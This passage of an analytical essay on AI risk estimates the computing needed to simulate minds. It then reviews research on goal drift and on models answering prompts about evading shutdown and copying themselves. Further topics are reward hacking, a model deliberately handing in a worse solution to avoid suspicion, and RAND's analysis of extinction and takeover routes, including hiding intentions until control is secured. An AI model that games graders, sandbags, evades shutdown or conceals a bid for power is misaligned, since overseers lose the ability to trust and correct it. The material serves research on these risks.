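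More careful wording helps less than one might hope. Yampolskiy quotes a wish for immortality from the Open-Source Wish Project, whose contributors tried to make common wishes safe to grant. The wish specifies how fast the wisher's injuries must heal, what the wisher must say five times in order to die, and which international standard defines a year. Yampolskiy still calls it far from foolproof. Designers would do better to build an AI that understands what people mean, but if they could do that, they might not need the virtual world, because they could ask the AI to do what people want.

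Bostrom also worries about the simulated minds themselves. An AI might run detailed simulations of people to predict or manipulate them. Even a paperclip maximiser could do this to prepare for a negotiation. If those simulations are conscious, the AI could make vast numbers of them suffer and delete them once they were no longer useful, which Bostrom calls mind crime.

In Yampolskiy's universes, the other inhabitants can be characters without inner lives. But nobody knows whether a character could be convincing for a lifetime and still feel nothing. If the characters do feel something, an owner who chooses to be a tyrant has real victims. Contributors to TV Tropes have the same worry about Celest-A.I., which might let a psychopath torture sentient beings forever if the torture loosely counted as friendship and ponies.

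### Eight billion minds

The computing power needed to run simulated people depends mainly on how much each mind needs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. The usual method is to count signals. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, and each has perhaps 10⁴ connections and fires about once a second, so about 10¹⁵ signals cross a connection every second. If each signal takes one arithmetic operation, a computer needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

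The real figure could be lower or higher, depending on how often neurons fire and how much processing happens inside them. Carlsmith finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required.

For the hardware, take the H100, a widely used AI chip. The specifications from NVIDIA, its maker, range from 34 trillion operations a second to nearly 4,000 trillion, depending on how precise the numbers have to be, with a power draw of up to 700 watts. A round figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second is therefore reasonable. One chip then runs one mind at Carlsmith's central estimate, and 8 billion people need 8 billion chips. Together these draw

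8 × 10⁹ × 700 watts = 5.6 terawatts

World electricity demand was 31,779 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), or an average of 3.6 terawatts. The chips alone would need about one and a half times that much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running.

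| Operations a second per mind | Chips for 8 billion people | Power for the chips | Compared with world electricity | Minds that 16 million chips could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 80 million | 56 gigawatts | 1.5% | 1.6 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 8 billion | 5.6 terawatts | 1.5 times | 16 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 800 billion | 560 terawatts | 150 times | 160,000 |

With cooling, networks and other equipment included, a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. That raises the low estimate to about 112 gigawatts and the central one to about 11 terawatts. Business Today (2026), citing a Stanford report, puts the power use of all AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025.

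The low estimate is within reach of present industry. It requires four times as many chips as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, and about four times the power of today's AI data centres. Solar output alone grew by 636 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). That is an average of 73 gigawatts, so less than two years of such growth would cover the 112 gigawatts required. The chips and solar panels have other uses, and the system would have to buy them or take them.

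The central estimate requires 8 billion chips, 400 times the number sold by the end of 2025. That number tripled in 2025, and if it kept tripling every year, it would pass 80 million in the spring of 2027 and 8 billion in mid-2031. Epoch AI gives reasons to doubt that this growth will continue. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and the largest cloud companies have been increasing their spending by about 70% a year. If total spending grew at that rate for five more years, it would reach about $14 trillion a year.

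A system that didn't need to run people at full speed could use fewer chips. With 16 million chips, it could run each of 8 billion people for one five-hundredth of the time and keep them in storage otherwise. A day of experience would then take about 16 months, but the people inside would not notice.

Whether simulating people takes less electricity than supporting them physically depends on how much power a simulated mind needs. World electricity output is about 450 watts per person. At the central estimate, a simulated mind takes about 1,400 watts, including its share of the data centre. If electricity were the only constraint and simulated people counted fully, a virtual life would have to score about three times as well as a physical one to justify the power. At the low estimate, a mind takes 14 watts, so the electricity that one living person now uses could run 32 simulated ones. Uploading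 would then be worthwhile even if a virtual life scored only a thirtieth as well.

That would be dangerous for anyone who agreed to be copied but wanted to go on living in the physical world. The system could support dozens of copies with the resources the original uses, so it would have a reason to get rid of the original.

A full comparison would also include the food, fuel and land that living people use, which would favour simulation, and the factories that make the chips, which would favour leaving people where they are. Chips are also improving. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while its power use roughly tripled each year. OpenAI therefore got about a third more computing from each watt every year. At that pace, the power needed to run a simulated mind would fall tenfold in about eight years.

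### Copying a particular person

Carlsmith's figures are for a system that can do what a brain can do. He leaves open whether that system would be conscious or would continue a particular person's life, and uploading a person presumably requires both.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the causes of those outputs inside the brain. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it doesn't.

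Emulation could take far more computing. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much would be needed to emulate one brain at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports that people at a workshop on the subject expected the necessary level to require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second. At 10¹⁸, emulating 8 billion people would take 5,600 terawatts, about 3% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At 10²⁵, it would take hundreds of thousands of times more power than all of that sunlight. These estimates are very rough, but at the upper one, only a system that had already spread well beyond Earth could upload everyone.

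Simpler models of neurons need less arithmetic but a lot of memory. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues allow 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes for each neuron. At those rates, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so simulating one person's brain would take about 30 to 340 chips for the arithmetic and 16,000 to 32,000 to hold the data.

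On those figures, 16 million H100s would have room for only 500 to 1,000 people at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between chips, rather than raw speed, as the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammals. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its connections, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

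### Why scanning holds up uploading

To emulate a brain, researchers first record its activity in the living animal. Then they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This yields a wiring map, or connectome. Finally, researchers build a model with the same wiring, adjust it until its activity matches the recordings, and test it in a simulated or robotic body.

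They have done most of this for a few small animals, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Share of neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | about ten complete maps | about half | reproduce some basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete brain maps for both sexes | tens of thousands of neurons | predict responses involved in feeding and grooming |
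| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, corrections under way | about 80% | hold position in a current by sight |
| Mouse | tens of millions | one cubic millimetre | about 1% | parts of the cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | tiny clinical samples | tests of scale with simplified neurons |

In the human sample, people have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or about 20 exabytes with the best compression so far. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 for zebrafish larvae. At $100 a neuron, one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of zebrafish larvae. AI tools are already sharply reducing the cost of tracing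 neurons and correcting errors.

Even a perfect wiring map would not be enough to emulate a brain. Electron microscope images contain little information about the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Recordings from the living brain could supply some of what is missing, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation must include, and because the scan destroys the brain, nobody can go back to measure a detail that later proves essential.

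The bottleneck for uploading is therefore getting enough information out of a brain to reproduce how it works. More research might remove that bottleneck, but more chips would not. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so capable AI systems could add a lot of thinking to a small field. They would still need microscopes, laboratory animals, donated brains and time to run experiments.

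A system with a looser definition of a person could avoid these requirements. If its goal accepts anything that talks like the original person, it can fill its virtual world with models trained on people's diaries and messages, which existing technology can produce. A badly specified goal can be easier to carry out than a well-specified one, and in this case the system would replace everyone with imitations.

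### What would it take to leave people in their bodies?

If people keep their own brains, nobody has to scan or emulate anything. Scientists already put living zebrafish larvae in virtual environments. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a larva's head was held still while patterns of light moved around it. Electrodes picked up signals from its motor nerves, and when it tried to swim, the scene moved in response. A microscope recorded the activity of about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours.

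A headset can already give a person the sights and sounds of a virtual world, and AI-generated worlds are improving quickly. In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, an AI model that turns a written description into a scene a user can explore in real time. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes. A conventional game world lasts as long as its servers run, but programmers have to build it first.

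Touch, taste, balance and the feeling of moving are harder to fake. Brain implants mostly carry signals out of the brain. The company Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024, and its 1,024 electrodes let a paralysed man move a cursor by thinking. Implants that carry sensations in are much cruder. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve at about 20 points, whereas the optic nerve alone has about a million fibres. No device comes close to the full immersion that would pass Yampolskiy's test.

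The computing could use little power. If each person needed only a 10-watt headset, 8 billion people would need 80 gigawatts. Worlds that an AI generates from moment to moment would need more. At one H100 per person, they would take 5.6 terawatts, as much as simulating everyone's mind at Carlsmith's central estimate. Sharing would reduce that, because a thousand people could use the same virtual city.

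Residents would also need food, water, washing, exercise and medical care for the rest of their lives. Yampolskiy says only in a parenthesis that robots would do this, but it is the bottleneck for moving everyone in permanently. Without a good interface, people could make do with a headset and a less convincing world, but human carers could replace robots only as long as some people stayed outside. If one machine could look after ten people, the system would need 800 million of them, plus others to run the farms, hospitals and power stations. Whether machines could do all that without human labour is a separate question. If the system's goal allowed people to spend only part of the day in a virtual world, it would need no robots, because residents could take off their headsets and look after themselves.

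## Do present AI systems have fixed, narrow goals?

Experiments so far have not shown that any present AI system holds one unchanging goal about the world, as a paperclip maximiser does. Researchers have observed weaker tendencies that are easy to mistake for a fixed goal. Some language models stick stubbornly to a task given in a prompt, and some models trained by reinforcement learning tend to do whatever they believe will earn reward. However, an agent can pursue a task for a long time and still drop it when the next instruction arrives, and a model that seeks reward will change its behaviour if it comes to believe that something else earns the reward.

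### Does a language model compare plans?

A 2023 post, *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, argues that language models have no mechanism for comparing plans by a utility function. Bostrom's hypothetical AI that makes 32 paperclips would need one to choose its next action. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. A program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The designers don't write a utility function or a list of plans.

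This is a good reason not to assume that language models behave like the ideal planners in the delusion-box argument. It doesn't show that they have no goals, because training can produce abilities that nobody designed. A system can also push towards an outcome without comparing plans. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes a Twitter agent running on GPT-4 that revised its tweets over several rounds of feedback. Nobody was training the model, but its tweets became more engaging and more toxic, even when it was prompted to avoid toxic tweets.

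Reinforcement learning is a more direct way to make a system pursue goals. For language models, the reward usually comes from a program or another model that scores each attempt at a task. Pan also tested agents on a set of text adventure games. Agents trained to maximise reward behaved less morally and sought power more than agents that chose their actions at random. Simple interventions made the trained agents behave better.

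Even so, a model can learn to do what earns reward without pursuing reward itself. *Physics of RL*, a post that presents a mathematical toy model of such training, describes an extreme case in which a model memorises a good action for every training environment. That model would score perfectly in training without having any concept of reward.

### Sticking to a given task

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested how long a model keeps to a goal given in its prompt. Each model played a portfolio manager at an imaginary investment firm, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

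The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when left alone, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Given a plain statement of the goal, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was to make profits. Emails that appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for instance towards pension funds, caused more drift than blunt demands.

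Drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that the assigned goal, either profit or low emissions, was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other. The stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, responded most to this wording. Both had scored above 0.9 with the plain profit goal, so how firmly they kept to a goal depended heavily on a few sentences in the prompt.

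A harder version tested whether an instrumental goal could turn into a final one. The agent first had to make money as a step towards cutting emissions, then switch to cutting them once the fund was large enough. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its new investments, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, or about 86,000 tokens (pieces of words). In the hardest setting, though, it often failed to sell the high-emission shares it already held, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

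Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing the text given to the agents. When they replaced the profit-making phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift went away. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also began to drift in its investments when it continued from GPT-4o mini's records.

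Bostrom's agent keeps its final goal because it can foresee that a change would leave the goal unfulfilled. Whether these agents kept their goals depended on things such as the wording of the prompt and the examples in the text. All four models date from 2024. Newer ones may stay on a task for much longer, but the goal would still come from the prompt.

### Resisting shutdown on paper

*InstrumentalEval*, a benchmark from February 2025, tests whether models trained by reinforcement learning pursue the instrumental goals that Bostrom predicted, such as survival and more resources, more often than other models do. Each model answers prompts designed to elicit this behaviour, and a second model judges whether each answer shows it.

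Results for a single model cannot settle that comparison, but they give an idea of what the benchmark measures. In a later implementation, GPT-4o showed the behaviour in 54% of its answers. The published rates fit 41 answers out of 76:

| Type of prompt | Answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Evading shutdown | 19 of 20 |
| Running multiple copies of itself | 11 of 13 |
| Hiding unwanted behaviour | 6 of 11 |
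| Strategically appearing aligned | 4 of 11 |
| Hacking computer systems | 1 of 10 |
| Deceptive behaviour | 0 of 11 |

GPT-4o also did the grading. With the original code, its figure for strategically appearing aligned was 7 of 11 rather than 4, so small differences between categories mean little. More importantly, a model that describes how to evade shutdown in one answer may have no lasting interest in staying switched on. An agent that valued survival as a means to a final goal would seek it across many tasks, including those where nobody had mentioned survival.

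### Loopholes and graders

A model can exploit a faulty reward without thinking about reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this kind of reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn reward and acting on it. Suppose a model could cheat on a programming task by writing code that passes the tests without solving the task. If it decides not to because a grader would probably notice, it is seeking reward but not hacking it. A model that solves the task as intended, without considering the grader, does neither.

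*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is mainly about reward hacking. In the experiment, language models were trained in four games, each with a loophole that the instructions did not mention. A model could score higher by behaving safely only when the situation looked like a test, by copying text to raise an automatic metric, by changing an exposed score field, or by overstating its confidence in its own answers. The last loophole resembles the self-grading experiment by Africa and Ting.

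Models often found the loopholes, and in some cases their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer watching only that measure would have seen nothing wrong. The tricks carried over to other games to a limited extent. They also passed from a stronger model to others that learned from its answers, and in several cases they were harder to remove from a model that had learned them through reinforcement learning than from one that had copied them. A single drive to raise the score would probably carry over more widely, so the limited transfer suggests a collection of habits instead, some of them hard to remove.

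To find out whether a model follows the grader itself, researchers have to separate what the grader wants from what everybody else wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by giving models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If *R* is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

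gap = *R*(grader prefers it, users don't) − *R*(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's taste when it conflicts with the users' taste. The conflict is necessary because a model that learns only the grader's taste may follow it for the users' sake, assuming that they share it.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

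The largest effect was on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so the belief that finishing the task is rewarded hardly changed its behaviour. The belief that honesty is rewarded made it keep its promises most of the time.

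Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party every time on short programming tasks, but on three other tests a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to the training of that model, which started out favouring the grader. In another check, training a different model to cheat on tests raised its average gap from 33 to 86 percentage points.

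The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Either this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking, or the method failed to detect it in Olmo.

There is also evidence from newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained access to the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was reasoning about a grader, but we cannot infer from one episode how general the motive is.

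### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A habit can spread during training even if nobody rewards it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, for a trait that an attempt either has or lacks,

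change in share = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) / average reward

Here *p* is the share of attempts with the trait, *a* is their average reward, and *b* is the average reward of the others. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of attempts, and these earn 0.7 on average while the rest earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.52, so one round of selection raises the share by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.52, or about 3.5 percentage points. If the rewards stayed the same, the trait would appear in more than half of attempts after seven rounds. Language-model training doesn't copy attempts in exact proportion to reward, but Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked the changes in models they tested.

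The rewards would change, because the model also gets better at the tasks without thinking about the grader. Once it does equally well with or without thinking about the grader, *a* − *b* is zero and the habit stops spreading. The outcome depends on whether the habit becomes widespread before then.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Each environment reinforces a habit that carries over between environments, while a skill that suits only one gets little reinforcement from the others.

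Suppose practice in one environment strengthens the habit of thinking about the grader 5% as much in every other environment, but strengthens a task-specific skill only 0.5% as much. With 10 other environments, training strengthens the habit 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5 times as much as one environment alone would, and the skill 1.05 times as much. With 100 others, the figures are 6 and 1.5. Spreading a fixed training budget over more environments reduces the practice in each, but this affects the habit and the skill equally, so the habit keeps its advantage.

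The toy model assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. It also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not help the reward-seeking approach, an assumption its author considers unrealistic. A commenter points out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training may therefore favour general competence as much as an interest in the grader.

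Better measurements could help test such arguments. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

Good behaviour learned in one area can also carry over to others. OpenAI reports that training beneficial traits through reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover.

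### A single goal about the world

To find a paperclip maximiser among present systems, researchers would need to see a model work towards the same outcome in unrelated tasks without being prompted to. The model would also have to keep doing so after new instructions and when it believes nobody is grading it. The o3 experiment comes closest to such a test, since it changes what the model believes rather than what the prompt tells it. But it found that the model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting, which may be absent in other settings.

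A model that pursued reward for its own sake in every setting would also have a fixed, narrow goal, though one about a signal rather than the world. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly suggestive of a motive to do well in training and evaluations.

A hidden goal about the world would be hard to rule out. A model with such a goal might please its graders to avoid retraining, and it would behave just like a model that wanted only their approval while they were watching. The measure used on o3 does not distinguish between the two. Models can also recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 identified the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

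However, a harmful goal can come from instructions instead of training. The agents in the trading experiment became almost single-minded after receiving a few sentences of instructions to pursue one thing and ignore the rest. If a person gives an agent a harmful goal this way and the agent accepts it, the fixed goal may be the person's, and the AI system is one of the means of pursuing it.

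## What does a plan for mass harm need besides intelligence?

To harm millions of people, an actor needs control over a physical system that can do the damage, people who will help or at least not interfere, and enough time to finish. Intelligence makes these easier to get, but a very intelligent actor can still lack them. This applies both to a person who gives an AI agent a harmful goal and to an AI system that acquired one in training.

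### RAND's search for an extinction plan

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report from the American research organisation RAND, covers the most extreme case, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues examined whether an AI could kill everybody, not whether it would try. Their hypothesis, which one convincing scenario would refute, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread.

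They set a very high bar for extinction. The collapse of civilisation didn't count, because a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the population. Vermeer points out that a disease killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000 out of 8.2 billion, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million.

The team examined three threats. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads between them, too few to hit everyone directly or contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. An AI that controlled every warhead could kill an enormous number of people, but some would probably survive.

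Pathogens were harder to dismiss. Vermeer thinks it is probably possible to design ones that are lethal enough, and that an AI could help them spread around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves once they learned of the pandemic, and the AI would then have to reach them.

In the climate scenario, ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable even if an AI sped it up. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team concluded that a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave people nowhere to live. The world makes more plastic than that every year, but somebody would have to make the gases on that scale without international monitors finding out.

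The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, shows how much RAND's three verdicts differ. The team could neither establish that pathogens are a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. They found one method that could physically work, the climate scenario, which they called "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of their hypothesis. But they could not say how AI would make it easier to carry out.

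Three scenarios are also weak support for a claim about all possible scenarios. Critics of the study object that a much more capable AI would have no reason to limit itself to these three. Their objection is a good reason for less confidence in the hypothesis, although they do not describe a fourth method in any detail. RAND's team also accepts that an adversary might combine methods, so no single method would have to reach everybody.

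### Four requirements

The team identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to get people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any of these would fail. But he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

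The requirement for an objective seems to conflict with the story of the paperclip maximiser, which is not hostile to people. Vermeer writes that none of his scenarios could happen by accident. He and the story can both be right because they concern systems with very different means. An AI that had to rely on people's weapons and factories would meet resistance at every stage, so it would not come close to causing extinction unless it aimed to. Hostility matters less the more machinery a system controls, and an AI that already ran enough to rebuild the surface of the Earth could cause extinction as a side effect.

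Control over physical systems may become easier to get. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, point out that millions of robots are already in use, including self-driving cars, drones and household machines. They warn that an adversary using AI might one day need only a software update to take over robots that other people had installed. The main obstacle would then be computer security rather than acquiring machines. They expect robots to do more good than harm in most settings. They recommend building security in from the start and favouring specialised designs, since a robot that can only mow lawns is of little use for running a factory.

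RAND has also run an exercise about a robot insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). The participants gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan made in advance.

Each helper brings skill or access to a plan but also makes it harder to hide, because they might notice it and report it. If, for illustration, each helper has an independent 2% chance of doing so, a plan with 10 helpers stays secret about 82% of the time, and one with 100 helpers about 13% of the time. If the actor deceives well enough to cut that chance to 0.1%, a plan with 100 helpers stays secret about 90% of the time. Skill at deception therefore affects how large a plan can get, as well as whether any one person believes a lie.

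The last requirement matters most in the pandemic scenario. The RAND team expects that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down before the AI had found every isolated community. A paperclip maximiser would have more reason to avoid that shutdown than a purely destructive system, because its goal requires it to keep making paperclips afterwards. As long as it needs people to run the power stations, it has a reason to keep them alive.

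### Would taking control be easier than killing everyone?

Critics also argue that the study set the wrong test. Conquerors seldom kill everybody in the territory they want. They kill or disable enough people to end resistance, and then rule the rest. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. The dead made up

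1,150 / 9,000,000 = 0.013%

of the population. Once an AI had taken control in this way, it could take as long as it liked over anything else it wanted, including extinction.

This calculation leaves out the German army. Germany had invaded four days earlier, its troops already held part of Rotterdam, and it was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch surrendered because of what Germany could still do to them. Countries do not give in at a fixed share of deaths. In 1940 and 1941, bombing killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain, or 0.09% of its 48 million people. That is seven times the share in the Dutch example, but Britain fought on, and Germany could not land an army there. The Soviet Union won the war after losing about 27 million of its roughly 190 million people, or 14%.

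The Dutch example supports the claim that conquest can take far less killing than extinction, but it provides no evidence that conquest takes few means. Germany needed an army to win, and then needed Dutch officials, police and railway workers to keep the country running for five years. An AI would also depend on computers that people can switch off, a problem the German army did not face. If it made open threats before its hardware was secure, it would warn the people who controlled its electricity.

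Even so, RAND's requirements would be much looser for an AI that sought control. It would not need extinction as its objective, because power is useful for almost any goal, and it would not have to manage without human labour, because the people it ruled could do the work. It would still need a credible threat or some other hold over people, and it would have to hide its intentions until it had one.

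An AI might gain control without violence. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* distinguishes between a superhuman AI that destroys humanity rapidly and one that comes to control the future by gradually accumulating power and resources. The gradual route requires people to keep handing over money, decisions and access for years. They might do so without being deceived, for example if businesses found that AI managers made more profit.

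RAND treats loss of control as a separate subject. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers foster a strong safety culture and design systems to be secure from the start. The extinction study is therefore best read as answering a narrow question, and its result offers little reassurance to anyone whose main worry is an AI in charge of living people.

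The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what would have to improve: long-term autonomous planning, hiding actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown, and gaining access to real-world systems. A better model could have most of these skills, but its access would also depend on which systems people let it use and how well they secure the others.

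### Capability and power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case against fears of superintelligence on the difference between capability and power. They argue that the word "intelligence" blurs the two, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but accumulated knowledge, tools and technology have given them the power to alter the planet's climate.

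Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people would lose control only if growing capability gave AI systems great power and the systems then used it against human interests. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think that nobody can stop AI from gaining that power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but want to stop it from turning into power. They would give each system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs. They expect market forces to encourage these controls, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

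"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a robot sent to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The paper argues that a system must do well at unimportant tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a literal-minded machine would never gain access to the world's steel supply.

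This would probably catch a clumsy paperclip maximiser. It is less reliable against one that understands why it is on trial and behaves well until it has more power. The long-sighted agent with the delusion box does this while its chances of securing itself are poor. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers have an advantage over a model because they can examine its insides, and they can use other AI systems to help detect deception.

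The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI may not need to seize power, because people will give it power voluntarily. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the slow spread of AI tools in hospitals and criminal justice. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. It also describes how the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. Its owners took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The paperclip robot's owners might also keep using it after it misbehaved, if it were useful enough.

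In the forecasters' scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. This is a serious gap when applying their argument to mass harm, since armed forces own many of the physical systems that could cause it. A hospital's slowness to buy software is weak evidence that a general losing a war would be slow to use AI.

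The AI Futures Project concedes, however, that industrial uses face more barriers, especially if they require new robots or rebuilt factories. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment gives it some influence over one patient, but not control of a chemical plant. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where power depends on machinery that takes years to build and that people can inspect, and weaker where one official can grant access in an afternoon.

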